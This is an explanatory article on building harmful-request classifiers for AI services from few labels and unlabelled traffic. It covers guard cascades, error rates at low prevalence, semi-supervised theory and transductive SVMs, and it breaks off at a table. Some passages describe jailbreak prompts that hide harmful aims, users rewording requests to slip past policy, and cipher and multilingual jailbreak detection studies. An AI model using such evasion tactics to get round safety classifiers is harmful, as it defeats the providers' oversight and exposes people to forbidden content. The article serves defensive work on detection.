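# Training harmful-request classifiers from few labels and unlabelled traffic

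## The task, the data and the assumptions

A harmful-request classifier is a model that scores how likely a request to an AI system is to seek something the provider's policy forbids. Companies that offer large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, run these classifiers alongside them to catch requests for things like working malware or an email that impersonates a bank. Developers usually build the classifiers with supervised learning, in which people label many past requests as harmful or benign and a training procedure fits the model to those labels. Labels cost money and harmful requests are rare, but every deployed service accumulates traffic that nobody has labelled. Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled requests and many unlabelled ones, and it works only if the traffic has a certain structure.

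### What goes in and what comes out

The classifier takes the text of a request, sometimes with the preceding conversation, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The operator sets a threshold, and the system flags every request that scores above it. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes an input guard, which screens the request before it reaches the main model, and an output guard, which screens the reply before it reaches the user. Blocking a request at the input guard avoids running the main model. The output guard is meant to catch harmful replies to requests that looked innocent.

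A flagged request need not be refused. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) treats the verdict of its Russian and English filter as one input to a moderation policy, not as the whole decision. Large providers run classifiers in sequence. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI first screens for biology and self-harm content with small, fast classifiers that miss little of the relevant material, then has a slower reasoning model review what they select. The slower model uses too much compute to run on everything. In some launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute.

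Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a similar cascade at Anthropic, aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage costs very little because it reuses numbers that the language model computes anyway. These numbers form a representation (also called an embedding), the vector by which a model encodes a text. Such a vector can have thousands of coordinates, and texts with similar content tend to have similar vectors. The first stage is a linear probe, about the simplest rule one can apply to a vector z:

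p(harmful) = σ(w·z + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ maps w·z + b to a value between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags a text exactly when w·z + b is above zero. The points where w·z + b equals zero form a flat surface, the decision boundary, with flagged texts on one side and the rest on the other. Cunningham and colleagues apply the rule at each token (a word or piece of a word) of the request and reply. During training they average w·z + b over a sliding window, so that one odd token cannot cause a whole conversation to be flagged. A more elaborate classifier has a curved boundary, which also separates flagged texts from the rest. With few labels, many different boundaries fit the labelled points equally well, so the choice among them has to depend on something other than the labels.

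### Why labels are few

Labelling a request means applying a policy to it. In the traditional method, as OpenAI describes it, staff curate thousands of safe and unsafe examples by hand under a written policy. The classifier is trained on these examples without seeing the policy, so it has to learn the boundary between safe and unsafe requests from what the unsafe examples have in common. If the policy changes, the company must retrain the classifier, which Fortune (2025) pointed out requires collecting new examples.

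OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that take a policy as input at inference time, partly to reduce the need for labelled data. But it acknowledges in its technical report, *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform these models.

Privacy limits who can label the data. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled about 10,000 requests that real users had sent to a public chatbot. They did the labelling themselves instead of using crowdworkers, because the requests might contain personal information. They called the process highly costly, even though an automatic toxicity filter had saved them about 60% of the work. The four annotators reached 96.11% agreement on a shared trial set of 720 requests, but only 7.22% of those requests were toxic, so a disagreement rate of nearly 4% is large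 relative to the toxic class.

Each harmful example costs more to find and label when harmful requests are rare. If one request in 200 is harmful, a team that labels 1,000 requests at random will find about five harmful ones. For a new kind of misuse, it may find none. OpenAI recommends its policy-reading models for emerging harms and for developers who lack enough samples of a given risk. Unlabelled requests, by contrast, accumulate through normal use, in whatever mix of topics and languages users bring.

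### A rule for every request, or labels for one batch

Suppose a provider holds l labelled requests and u unlabelled ones. An inductive method produces a rule that applies to any later request. A transductive method labels only the u requests it was given. *Semi-Supervised Learning* (Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien, 2006), a collection that set out much of the field's vocabulary, stresses that "transductive" and "semi-supervised" are not synonyms. A semi-supervised method can be either transductive or inductive, because "semi-supervised" describes the data a method uses and "transductive" describes the kind of answer it returns.

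A live filter needs an inductive rule, because it must classify requests that arrive after training. Transduction suits a fixed collection, such as last month's logs, which a provider may want to label to investigate accounts or train a later classifier. When new requests are added, a purely transductive method has to repeat the whole calculation, and some of the old labels may change.

Vladimir Vapnik, the statistician who introduced transductive inference in the 1970s, preferred it where it applies because "one should not solve a more difficult problem as an intermediate step". A rule for every possible request decides infinitely many cases, when the user asked about only u of them. In his chapter of *Semi-Supervised Learning*, Vapnik counts the choices that remain when the n points to be labelled are fixed. Any family of yes-or-no rules, even an infinite one, can label those points in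 at most 2ⁿ different ways, and a simple family often in far fewer. Rules that give the n points the same labels belong to one equivalence class and are interchangeable for labelling this batch, so the learner only has to select from a finite list of labellings.

The evidence for this argument was weak when the book appeared. If a transductive method beats an inductive one trained only on the labelled points, the cause may be Vapnik's principle or just the transductive method's access to the unlabelled points. The editors saw ample evidence for the second explanation and knew of no experiment that isolated the first. Their own benchmark showed no systematic advantage for transductive methods. A provider can therefore choose between inductive and transductive methods according to whether it needs a filter or a labelled archive.

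### The assumptions

Unlabelled requests provide information about p(x), the distribution of requests, including which kinds are common and which lie close together. A classifier must estimate p(y|x), the probability that a request x has the label y. Knowing p(x) helps with this only if p(x) and p(y|x) are related, and unlabelled data can make a classifier worse if they are not. The standard assumptions state this relationship in different ways.

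The ordinary *smoothness assumption*, on which all supervised learning relies, is that if two points are close, their labels should be close too. The semi-supervised form applies this to points that are close together in a dense region. For example, "How do I reset my router?" and a request for the steps to restart a wifi box have vectors that lie close together in a dense region, so a benign label on one should hold for the other. Requests separated by a sparse gap need not share a label, but if a chain of closely spaced requests links two distant ones through a dense region, both ends should have the same label, even if they share hardly a word.

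The *cluster assumption* is that points in the same cluster are likely to belong to the same class. For example, "Write a cover letter for a warehouse job" sits among thousands of requests for help with job applications, and if the assumption holds, one benign label could be enough to label them all. A class can span several clusters. Harmful requests may form one group about fake bank emails, another about drug synthesis and several more, provided that benign requests seldom fall into those groups.

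An equivalent formulation is low-density separation, which assumes that the decision boundary should lie in a region with few points. A boundary through a dense region would split a cluster between two classes. Chapelle and his co-editors illustrate the idea with images of handwritten digits. A shape halfway between a 0 and a 1 would be a very elongated zero, which almost nobody writes. Requests halfway between permitted and forbidden may be much more common than such shapes.

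The *manifold assumption* is that high-dimensional data lie roughly on a low-dimensional manifold, a surface that may curve through the larger space but looks flat from close up. For example, users will send the request "Write a note asking my neighbour to turn the music down" in versions that are politer or angrier, longer or shorter. Each version's vector may have thousands of coordinates, but the versions differ in only a few respects, so their vectors lie near a surface with few dimensions. Having fewer dimensions helps because volume grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and so does the number of examples needed to estimate a density. Distances between pairs of points also become more alike in high dimensions, and hence less informative. A method that measures distance along the manifold avoids much of this trouble.

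The assumptions overlap. A cluster is often defined as a set of points that short curves can connect without leaving dense regions. Under that definition, the cluster assumption is a special case of semi-supervised smoothness. If the manifold approximates the dense regions, semi-supervised smoothness becomes ordinary smoothness, with distance measured along the manifold. All the assumptions also depend on how requests are encoded, because the encoding determines which requests are close together. An assumption may hold under an encoding that groups requests by topic but fail under one that groups them by tone.

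### Counting errors when harm is rare

Four counts describe a classifier's results at a given threshold: harmful requests it flags (TP), harmful requests it misses (FN), benign requests it flags (FP) and benign requests it lets through (TN). The common measures are calculated from these counts.

- Recall is TP/(TP + FN), the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches.
- The false positive rate is FP/(FP + TN), the share of benign requests that it wrongly flags. Some authors report specificity or the true negative rate, which is one minus this figure.
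- Precision is TP/(TP + FP), the share of flags that are correct.
- F1 is 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall). It is high only when both are high.
- AUROC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen benign one, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

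Precision depends on prevalence, the share of requests in the traffic that are harmful, written π. With recall r and false positive rate f,

precision = πr/(πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.5%, or 5,000, are harmful. A classifier with 90% recall catches 4,500 of them. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,950 of the 995,000 benign requests, so more than two thirds of its flags are wrong. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% reduces the wrong flags to 995. The last row of the table shows the original classifier, with the 1% false positive rate, at a prevalence of 7.1%.

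| Prevalence | False positive rate | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% | 46% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 4,500 | 995 | 82% | 86% |
| 7.1% | 1% | 63,900 | 9,290 | 87% | 89% |

The first and last rows describe the same classifier, with the same recall, false positive rate and AUROC, on different traffic. Plain accuracy is misleading here because at 0.5% prevalence a filter that flags nothing is right 99.5% of the time, while the classifier in the first row is right just under 99% of the time. AUROC is misleading in a less obvious way, because it averages over all thresholds, including those with false positive rates of 10% or 50%, which no operator of a busy service could tolerate.

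The detector in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) wrongly flags between 1.1% and 1.4% of prompts on average over seven benign benchmarks, depending on the language model it runs on. That average includes sets of code and mathematics problems on which it raised no false alarms. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions that is probably the closest of the seven to everyday use, the rate was between 2.9% and 6.1%. At 6.1%, the service in the example would face about 60,700 false alarms. On a Russian robustness test, HiveTraceGuard-Pro's filter flags 7.0% of benign turns and misses 11.5% of harmful ones. At those rates, about 6% of its flags would be correct if 0.5% of turns were harmful. A robustness test is harder than ordinary traffic, and the filter's developers advise operators to estimate both kinds of error on data like their own.

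*SITO* (2026), an outside test of a commercial text-safety service, does the same conversion for 1% prevalence. In social engineering, bullying and the recruitment of money mules, only 18–36% of flags would be correct. In three other categories the service flagged no harmless cases, but with only 115 to 118 harmless English cases per category, the test could not rule out a false positive rate of 3.2%, at which four flags in five would be wrong. Small test sets make it hard to confirm that a false positive rate is low enough for detecting rare harms.

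Much lower rates are possible in a narrow domain. Cunningham and colleagues ran Anthropic's cascade on production traffic in a shadow deployment, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the previous system. That figure includes correct flags, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of exchanges. It doesn't show how many harmful exchanges went unflagged.

### How common harmful requests are

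ToxicChat provides one of the few public measurements of prevalence. Lin and colleagues sampled first messages that users sent to an online demonstration of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, between March 30 and April 12, 2023. Of the 10,166 requests in the finished set, 7.10% were toxic, close to the 7.22% in the trial data. A separate label marks 1.75% of the set as "jailbreaking" requests, which hide a toxic aim in seemingly harmless text to trick the chatbot. People did not read the 4,668 requests that an automatic filter set aside as non-toxic. The filter had missed one toxic request in 48 on the trial data, so the true share may be slightly higher.

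The 7.10% figure may not apply to other services. The data came from users of a free research demonstration, many of them presumably curious about what it would refuse, and they differ from the customers of a coding assistant or a bank. The authors expected busier services such as ChatGPT to reflect users and languages better, but had no access to their data. More than 99% of the set is English, and it leaves out everything after a user's first message. Its labels follow a research definition of offensive content, whereas a provider's policy may permit a crude joke and forbid a polite question about nerve agents.

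The mismatch shows up in performance as well as in counts. When Lin and colleagues trained a small language model on a combination of older toxicity datasets, it reached an F1 of 42.7% on ToxicChat, compared with 72.1% for the same model trained on ToxicChat's own training half. Google's Perspective filter, at its recommended threshold, caught 2.7% of the toxic requests. Most of the older data came from social media, where people state their views, whereas chatbot users ask questions and give instructions.

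Better public data would have to come from the providers, but privacy makes it hard for them to release. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) draws on real moderation data but releases only aggregate statistics and sanitised formats, not raw content. ToxicChat therefore remains a standard test. OpenAI used it in 2025 to evaluate gpt-oss-safeguard and related models, whose F1 scores ranged from 75.9% to 81.3%. The share of harmful requests in ToxicChat may be many times higher than in a large service's traffic.

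## What unlabelled requests can and cannot reveal

A large enough log of unlabelled requests can pin down p(x), but it contains no labels from which to estimate p(y|x). The two quantities multiply to give the joint distribution of requests and labels,

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

and any p(x) can occur with any p(y|x). Only an assumption can connect them.

*Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization* (Mey and Loog, 2019), a survey of the theory, describes a model from Seeger (2000) in which one set of parameters, μ, determines which requests arrive, and another, θ, determines how labels depend on requests. A learner starts with a belief about each and updates it by Bayes' rule. If μ and θ are independent, unlabelled requests change only the belief about μ, however many the learner sees. The smoothness and cluster assumptions make μ and θ dependent.

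A few uses of unlabelled traffic need no such link, because a classifier's overall error is an average over p(x). The share of traffic that a filter flags is an upper limit on the share it flags wrongly, and a provider can count flags without labelling anything. The provider can also use the traffic to correct for chance imbalances in a small labelled sample. If coding questions make up 30% of the traffic but only 20% of the sample, it can give each labelled coding question a weight of 1.5. Mey and Loog report that Sokolovska and co-authors proved that such reweighting improves the estimate in large samples, but only if no setting of the classifier's parameters matches the true p(y|x). Without further assumptions, the known gains are modest.

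### When labels only have to name the groups

Castelli and Cover analysed the most favourable case in 1995. They supposed that the label comes first. With probability π a request is harmful and its text comes from a density f₁, and otherwise its text comes from a density f₀. Unlabelled traffic then follows the mixture

p(x) = π f₁(x) + (1 − π) f₀(x)

Unlabelled traffic is a mixture of two components, harmful and harmless requests. The mixture is identifiable if only one pair of components, in one proportion, could have produced it. In that case, a learner with unlimited unlabelled traffic can recover both components and their sizes, and it needs labels only to determine which component is harmful.

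A few labels are enough for that. Suppose each labelled request points to the correct naming with probability 0.9, because the components overlap a little. One label gives the wrong naming with probability 0.10. A majority of three errs if two or three of them point the wrong way, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, and a majority of five errs with probability 0.0086. In general, the error in excess of the best possible classifier's shrinks roughly like

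(2√(π(1 − π)) ∫ √(f₁(x) f₀(x)) dx)ⁿ

for n labels. The integral is 1 if the components are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. Without special assumptions the excess error shrinks like 1/√n, so that halving it takes four times as many labels. In Castelli and Cover's case, halving it takes a fixed number of extra labels, however small it already is.

Real traffic contains more than two groups. *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning* (Dan, Leqi and colleagues, 2018) studies the case of K groups, where the learner finds K regions from unlabelled data and names each one by a majority vote of the labels that fall in it. Even if the regions are perfect and equally large, the randomly labelled examples must include at least one from every region. The number of labels this takes grows like K log K, and is about 225 on average for 50 groups.

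Dan and colleagues had one class per component, but the same arithmetic applies to many groups and two labels, and rare groups increase the number of labels needed. If one kind of fraud accounts for 0.1% of requests, a team that labels at random will read 1,000 requests on average to find the first example, and it needs to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. The groups also have to match the labels reasonably well. Dan and colleagues measure the match in a region by the gap between the share of the correct label and the share of the next most common one. The number of labels their guarantee requires is inversely proportional to the square of this gap, so a region with half the gap needs four times as many labels.

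### What remains without a strong assumption

In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (2008), Ben-David, Lu and Pál concluded that unlabelled data cannot guarantee that a learner needs fewer labels without very strong assumptions about how the labels are distributed. They compared a learner that knows p(x), the distribution of inputs, with one that has only labelled examples, judging each on the labelling that is worst for it. They conjectured that knowing p(x) reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, which depends on the family of rules the learner may choose from, and proved this for simple families, such as single thresholds on a line.

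The constant can be large, and for some families the conjecture fails. In *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013) constructed a family of rules that can be learned only with unlabelled data. Each rule depends on a single yes-or-no feature of the input. The learner uses unlabelled data to find features that are almost always absent and discards the rules that depend on them, since answering "no" would nearly always be right if one of those rules were the true one. *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning* (2019) uses rules of the same kind to show that the saving in labels can also grow without limit across families that can be learned with or without unlabelled data.

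This way of saving labels works poorly for detecting rare harms. A feature that occurs in one request in 1,000 may be the only sign of a new fraud. A classifier that ignores it loses only 0.1% in accuracy but misses the fraud entirely. Most of the theory guarantees only a low overall error, which is as misleading as plain accuracy when harm is rare.

Theorists are still working out how far unlabelled data can reduce the number of labels needed when learners are not judged by their worst case. *Relatively Smart II* (2026) examines this question for learners that aim at error rates they can certify, and considers whether using fewer labels would require a much more complicated procedure.

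Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, explain why proofs that unlabelled data help can coexist with proofs that they don't. They model the data (here, requests) as a mixture of clusters, with the probability of a label varying smoothly within each one. A margin γ measures the gap between clusters, or their overlap if γ is negative. If γ is large, a learner with enough labels can find the clusters without unlabelled data. If γ is very close to zero, even the unlabelled data cannot show the boundaries between clusters. Unlabelled data help between these extremes, when they make it possible to distinguish clusters that the learner could not find from the labels alone.

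The range depends on the number of dimensions d. With m unlabelled requests, the smallest gap that the theory covers is proportional to

((ln m)²/m)^(1/d)

For a million requests, this expression is 0.014 in two dimensions and 0.42 in ten, on a scale where the data fill a cube with sides of length 1. Halving the second figure would take more than 1,000 times as much traffic. Request vectors with hundreds of coordinates are therefore useful only if the requests lie near a surface of far fewer dimensions. When the traffic does resolve the clusters, unlabelled data can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In ten dimensions, with sufficiently smooth label probabilities, halving the error takes about four times as many labels with unlabelled data, compared with roughly 1,000 times as many without it.

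Ben-David and colleagues showed that common semi-supervised methods can perform poorly even when each class forms its own single-peaked group, which seems ideal. Rarity can cause this kind of failure. In a simple one-dimensional example, benign requests follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful requests follow one of the same width with mean 3. If half the requests are harmful, the density has two humps, and the best boundary is at the dip between them, at 1.5. If 0.5% are harmful, the density falls steadily from its peak at 0 with no dip. The boundary with the fewest errors is then at about 3.26, but nothing in the shape of the density marks that point. A dip would appear only once the harmful mean reached some value between 4 and 5. If both curves were known to be bell-shaped, a learner could still separate them given enough traffic, but nobody knows the shape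 of the harmful distribution in advance.

A different condition applies to self-training, in which a classifier learns from labels that it has assigned itself. In 2021 Wei and co-authors proved that this works if each class has a property they called expansion. Let V be a small set of requests within one class, and let N(V) be the set of requests in that class that minor changes, such as a rewording, connect to V. The class expands by a factor c if, for every sufficiently small V,

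P(N(V)) ≥ min(c · P(V), 1)

where P is the share of the class that a set contains. Suppose V consists of the first classifier's mistakes. If V expands, most of its neighbours have correct labels, so training the model to give neighbours the same answer tends to overturn the mistakes. Provided that neighbours almost never belong to different classes, the final error is at most about 2/(c − 1) times the original. With c = 5, self-training halves the error.

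The theorem requires the first classifier to mislabel less than a third of each class, so it must already catch more than two thirds of harmful requests. A classifier trained on five harmful examples is unlikely to do so. Isolated groups also violate the theorem's assumptions. If 5% of harmful requests concern a fraud that resembles nothing else in the traffic, and the first classifier labels them all benign, those requests have no correctly labelled neighbours from which the mistake could be corrected.

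### Intent, text and policy

Schölkopf and co-authors proposed in 2012 that whether p(x) is informative about p(y|x) depends on which variable causes the other. As Mey and Loog explain it, this assumes that the distribution of a cause and the mechanism that turns it into an effect carry no information about each other. If x causes y, learning more about p(x) therefore reveals nothing about p(y|x). If y causes x, p(x) is a mixture of the distributions produced by different values of y, and its shape can help to separate them. For example, an illness causes its symptoms, so patients' unlabelled symptoms may fall into groups that correspond to illnesses. Unlabelled records of causes of illness, such as exposure to a toxin, would not help in this way.

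A writer's intent shapes the text of a request. Someone who wants to defraud bank customers writes a different text from someone who wants to reset a password. But the label on a request is a judgement that someone makes later, by applying a policy to the text. On that view, the text is a cause of the label, and unlabelled text should not help train the classifier.

Unlabelled traffic can help a provider recognise what people are trying to do, but it cannot show which of those aims the provider's policy forbids. Intent influences the text of a request, and the text in turn influences its label. The policy affects only this second step. If the provider changed its policy overnight, the same people would send the same kinds of request the next morning, so the distribution of requests, p(x), would stay the same while some labels changed. The label therefore cannot be a cause of the text. If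 a fraud ring joined the service instead, both the traffic and the number of harmful labels would change, as expected if intent causes text.

Existing systems and datasets fit this account. A user of OpenAI's policy-reading models can change the verdict on a text by editing the policy. In BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, people labelled question-and-answer pairs, and the same question can have different labels when paired with different answers. The account leaves out that some users, once they learn what a policy forbids, reword their requests to get around it, which makes the text depend on the policy. A provider can hardly rely on that dependence, because it comes from people trying to mislead the classifier.

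No amount of unlabelled traffic can show which requests a policy forbids. A security firm's assistant and a school's assistant might receive identical requests, even though the firm allows its staff to ask for working exploit code and the school does not. A method that uses only unlabelled traffic must produce the same groups and the same boundary for both. If the two policies differ on 3% of requests, the boundary's error rates at the firm and the school must add up to at least 3%, because the boundary misclassifies each of those requests under one of the policies.

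How much this matters depends on where the policies disagree. It matters little for a request for a nerve agent recipe, which almost any provider would forbid. If the firm and the school disagree about a whole cluster, each can set its own rule with a label or two. Unlabelled data do not help where a policy divides a cluster, for instance by allowing explanations of how a vulnerability works but not code that exploits it. Many real policies divide clusters in this way because they try to permit legitimate work on dangerous subjects.

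### Clusters of topic and language

Clusters may also reflect something other than harm. Suppose an encoder puts 1,000 chemistry requests together and 20 of them are harmful. Labelling the whole cluster benign is 98% accurate but misses every harmful request. Labelling it harmful catches all 20 but also produces 980 false alarms. A provider would prefer the second option only if it considered a missed request at least 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

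Labelling a random sample of requests may not reveal the problem. A team that labels 30 of the 1,000 requests has about a 54% chance of finding no harmful ones and would need to label about 140 to reduce that chance to 5%.

The mathematics of clusters can endorse the wrong answer here. In a theorem of Rigollet's from 2007, which Mey and Loog set out, the cluster assumption requires that the most probable label be the same throughout a cluster. If the encoder cannot distinguish the 20 harmful requests from the rest, each request in the cluster has a 2% probability of being harmful, and the most probable label is benign everywhere. The assumption holds. Rigollet's result is that the excess error of a majority vote within each cluster is at most

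2 Σ δᵢ exp(−nδᵢ²/2)

where δᵢ is the share of traffic in cluster i, multiplied by the average margin between the probabilities of the two labels. If the chemistry cluster holds a tenth of the traffic, δ is 0.096, and 1,000 labels multiply its term by about 0.01. The vote converges exponentially fast on a rule that catches nothing. Rigollet also defined clusters as connected regions where the density exceeds a chosen level, so rare harmful requests in sparse regions may belong to no cluster at all.

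Requests can cluster by language as strongly as by topic. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 60 English prompts, half of them jailbreaks, and their translations into ten other languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Swahili. The researchers plotted the internal vectors of four language models they had fine-tuned to detect jailbreaks in English, and in each plot the 11 languages formed 11 separate clusters. The plots used t-SNE, which flattens many dimensions into two and can exaggerate gaps, but the detection results support the same conclusion. When the researchers trained their own detector on English alone, the boundary it learned did not carry over to the other languages. Its precision over all 11 languages was 97.2%, but its recall was 10.6%, or about 35 of 330 jailbreaks.

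They then trained the detector on filtered machine translations of the English examples, and its F1 averaged 97.3% over five runs. When they left one of the ten added languages out of training and tested on it, F1 still averaged 97.1%, though it fell to 87.7% for Burmese. The labels came from only 540 English prompts, so translation extended a small labelled set to ten more languages. The high scores may be partly due to the small test set, which used versions of the same 60 prompts in every language.

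The paper's training method pulls together the vectors of any two prompts with the same label, so a request for malware and one for an explosive count as a match, even though the paper describes the vectors as representing intention. Jiang and colleagues also tried a version that pulled together only variants of a single prompt, which is closer to grouping by specific intent. That version caught every jailbreak but raised many more false alarms. Their experiments show that labels can reorganise a representation around the distinction between jailbreaks and benign prompts, but not that requests group by intent without labels.

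### Do harmful requests form groups of their own?

Qiu and Li (2026) measure this more directly in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*. They embedded the training examples with a general-purpose sentence encoder, clustered the harmful and benign examples separately, with 4 to 12 clusters per class, and used the centre of each cluster as a prototype. Their detector scores a new input by comparing its distances to the nearest harmful prototype and the nearest benign one. It can therefore work well only if inputs with the same label lie close together.

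Contrastive fine-tuning uses labels to train the encoder to move examples of the same class together and examples of different classes apart. It raised the detector's accuracy by 9.1 to 18.0 percentage points over the original encoder on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the detector reads | Accuracy of always answering "harmful" | Prototypes, original encoder | Prototypes, tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
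| WildGuardMix | Single prompts | 53.1% | 79.3% | 94.1% |
| WildJailbreak | Disguised prompts | 51.8% | 78.7% | 95.2% |
| BeaverTails | Questions with answers | 55.4% | 71.3% | 80.5% |
| TomGibbs | Attacks written in ciphers | 63.4% | 71.8% | 89.7% |

The original encoder's distances carry information about harm. On the first two benchmarks, using them gives accuracy about 26 points higher than always giving the same answer. On the cipher attacks the gain is only about 8 points, perhaps because an encoder trained on ordinary sentences represents ciphers poorly.

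These figures probably overstate what a provider would find in unlabelled traffic. Qiu and Li used labels to build the prototypes even when they left the encoder unchanged, and they developed the detector with 1,488 to 15,846 labelled examples, depending on the benchmark. More than half of each test set was harmful, so harmful inputs were common enough to form dense regions. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the same inputs might be scattered at the edges of benign clusters. Even the tuned detector wrongly flagged 5.0% of benign prompts on WildGuardMix, so only about 9% of its flags would be correct at 0.5% prevalence.

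Qiu and Li also trained a linear classifier on the same vectors. It gained less from the tuning, at most 12.6 points, so with the original encoder it must have scored at least 82% on WildGuardMix and 83% on WildJailbreak, several points more than the prototypes. The original vectors therefore contained information about harm that the distances between them did not fully reflect. A supervised classifier can use any direction that separates the labels, but methods that spread labels to nearby requests depend on distance, which in an untuned encoder may reflect mostly topic or style.

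Clearer clusters among the harmful examples did not improve detection either. In a further stage, Qiu and Li repeatedly clustered these examples and trained the encoder to separate the clusters. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when points lie much closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. On WildGuardMix, the score among harmful clusters rose from 0.22 to 0.89, but the score for harmful against benign inputs fell from 0.91 to 0.47. The prototype detector's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 91.2%, so a provider that chose its encoder by how cleanly the harmful examples clustered would have picked the less accurate one.

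Someone else's labels can only partly replace one's own. When Qiu and Li applied an encoder and prototypes from one benchmark to another, accuracy averaged 71.9% over 12 pairings. The average falls to 68.0% without the two pairings whose development and test data shared some prompts. The benchmarks differ in format as well as in what counts as harmful, so the loss in accuracy from switching benchmarks cannot be attributed to policy alone.

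A provider with an untuned encoder thus has a circular problem, because making distances reflect harm requires the labels it hoped to do without. To check how serious the problem is, staff can read the few requests in the raw traffic nearest to each labelled harmful request and count how many are also harmful. Using a balanced test set instead would understate the problem, because harmful requests have far more harmful neighbours there than in real traffic. If nearly all the neighbours are benign, a method that copies labels to nearby requests will produce mostly false alarms around the known harmful examples.

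## Labelling a whole batch at once: transductive support vector machines and label propagation

A provider can label all of last month's logs together instead of scoring one request at a time. A transductive support vector machine is trained to find a boundary far from both labelled and unlabelled requests, which builds low-density separation into the training objective. Label propagation links each request to similar ones and spreads the known labels along the links, which relies on the smoothness assumption. Both methods are more than twenty years old, and in practice they depend on a good estimate of how much of the batch is harmful.

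### A boundary that keeps clear of the traffic

An ordinary support vector machine learns only from labelled examples. Like a linear probe, it labels a request by the sign of its score, f(x) = w·x + b, with y = +1 for harmful and y = −1 for benign. Requests that score between −1 and 1 lie in the margin, a strip of width 2/‖w‖ around the boundary. The training objective favours a wide margin with few labelled examples inside it or on the wrong side. Each labelled example adds a penalty of max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which is zero when the example is outside the margin on the correct side.

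An unlabelled request has no y, so the transductive version gives it whichever label costs less. That leaves a penalty of max(0, 1 − |f(x)|), which is 1 for a request exactly on the boundary, 0.8 for a score of 0.2 or −0.2, and 0 for any score beyond 1 in either direction. The full objective to minimise is

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)) + C* Σ max(0, 1 − |f(xⱼ)|)

where the first sum runs over the labelled requests and the second over the unlabelled ones. C expresses confidence in the labels, and C* expresses confidence in the cluster assumption.

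Vapnik proposed the idea, and *Transductive Inference for Text Classification Using Support Vector Machines* (Joachims, 1999) applied it to documents. A later book chapter by Joachims, *Transductive Support Vector Machines*, gives the example of a search engine whose user marks a few results as relevant or irrelevant. The system must then sort the rest of a known collection. Sorting logged requests after an investigator has marked a few as harmful is much the same task. The chapter also connects the margin to Vapnik's argument about choosing from a finite list of labellings. As the required margin widens, fewer labellings of the batch are possible, and those that remain tend to follow the gaps between clusters.

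Finding the best labelling is difficult, because a batch of u requests has 2ᵘ candidates. Chapelle, Sindhwani and Keerthi (2008), in *Optimization Techniques for Semi-Supervised Support Vector Machines*, set out Joachims' search in these steps:

1. Train an ordinary support vector machine on the labelled requests and score the unlabelled ones.
2. Label the highest-scoring share r of the unlabelled requests harmful and the rest benign.
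3. Retrain on everything, giving the unlabelled requests a hundred-thousandth of their final weight C*.
4. Look for two unlabelled requests, one currently harmful and one currently benign, whose combined penalty would fall if they exchanged labels. Swap them, retrain, and continue until no such pair remains.
5. Increase the weight by half and return to step 4, until the weight reaches C*.

Every swap lowers the objective and the number of labellings is finite, so the search always stops, but it may not stop at the best labelling. The penalty on an unlabelled request peaks at f(x) = 0, so moving the boundary across a request raises the penalty before lowering it again. This makes the objective non-convex, so it can have many local minima, which are labellings that no small change improves even though a very different labelling would be better. The gradual increase in weight reduces the risk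 of stopping at one of these but does not remove it.

Chapelle and his co-authors compared ways of minimising the transductive SVM objective on a toy problem with two crescent-shaped clusters and one labelled point in each. An exhaustive search, which skipped only groups of labellings that could not contain the minimum, found the true minimum and classified every point correctly. Joachims' search mislabelled 68.8% of the points, which is worse than random guessing, and five other approximate methods mislabelled between 11% and 63.1%. These errors came from failing to minimise the objective, not from the objective itself. The choice of method also mattered on a text dataset, where two ways of minimising the same smoothed version of the objective gave error rates of 13.6% and 5.7%.

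The exhaustive search is practical only for small problems, such as those in this comparison, which had at most 200 examples. Collobert, Sinz and colleagues (2006) wrote that experiments clearly showed transductive support vector machines can improve considerably on ordinary ones when labels are few and unlabelled examples plentiful. They added that the available algorithms often could not handle large numbers of unlabelled examples, such as a provider's logs for a month.

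### The cost of assuming the wrong prevalence

The share r in step 2 prevents a trivial solution. Without it, the boundary could move to the edge of the data, leave nearly all unlabelled requests on one side and incur almost no penalty. Joachims' search keeps r fixed because each swap switches the labels of one request labelled harmful and one labelled benign. Chapelle and colleagues note that users set r from prior knowledge or copy it from the labelled examples.

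Copying the harmful fraction from the labelled set can ruin the result if that set is balanced. Suppose it has 50 harmful and 50 benign examples, and the batch has 100,000 requests, of which 500 (0.5%) are harmful. The method then has to label 50,000 requests harmful. Even if these include all 500 harmful requests, the other 49,500 are false alarms. In general, if the method labels a fraction r of the batch harmful and the true prevalence is π, precision cannot exceed π/r when r is above π, and recall cannot exceed r/π when r is below π.

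| Imposed share r | Requests labelled harmful | Highest possible precision | Highest possible recall |
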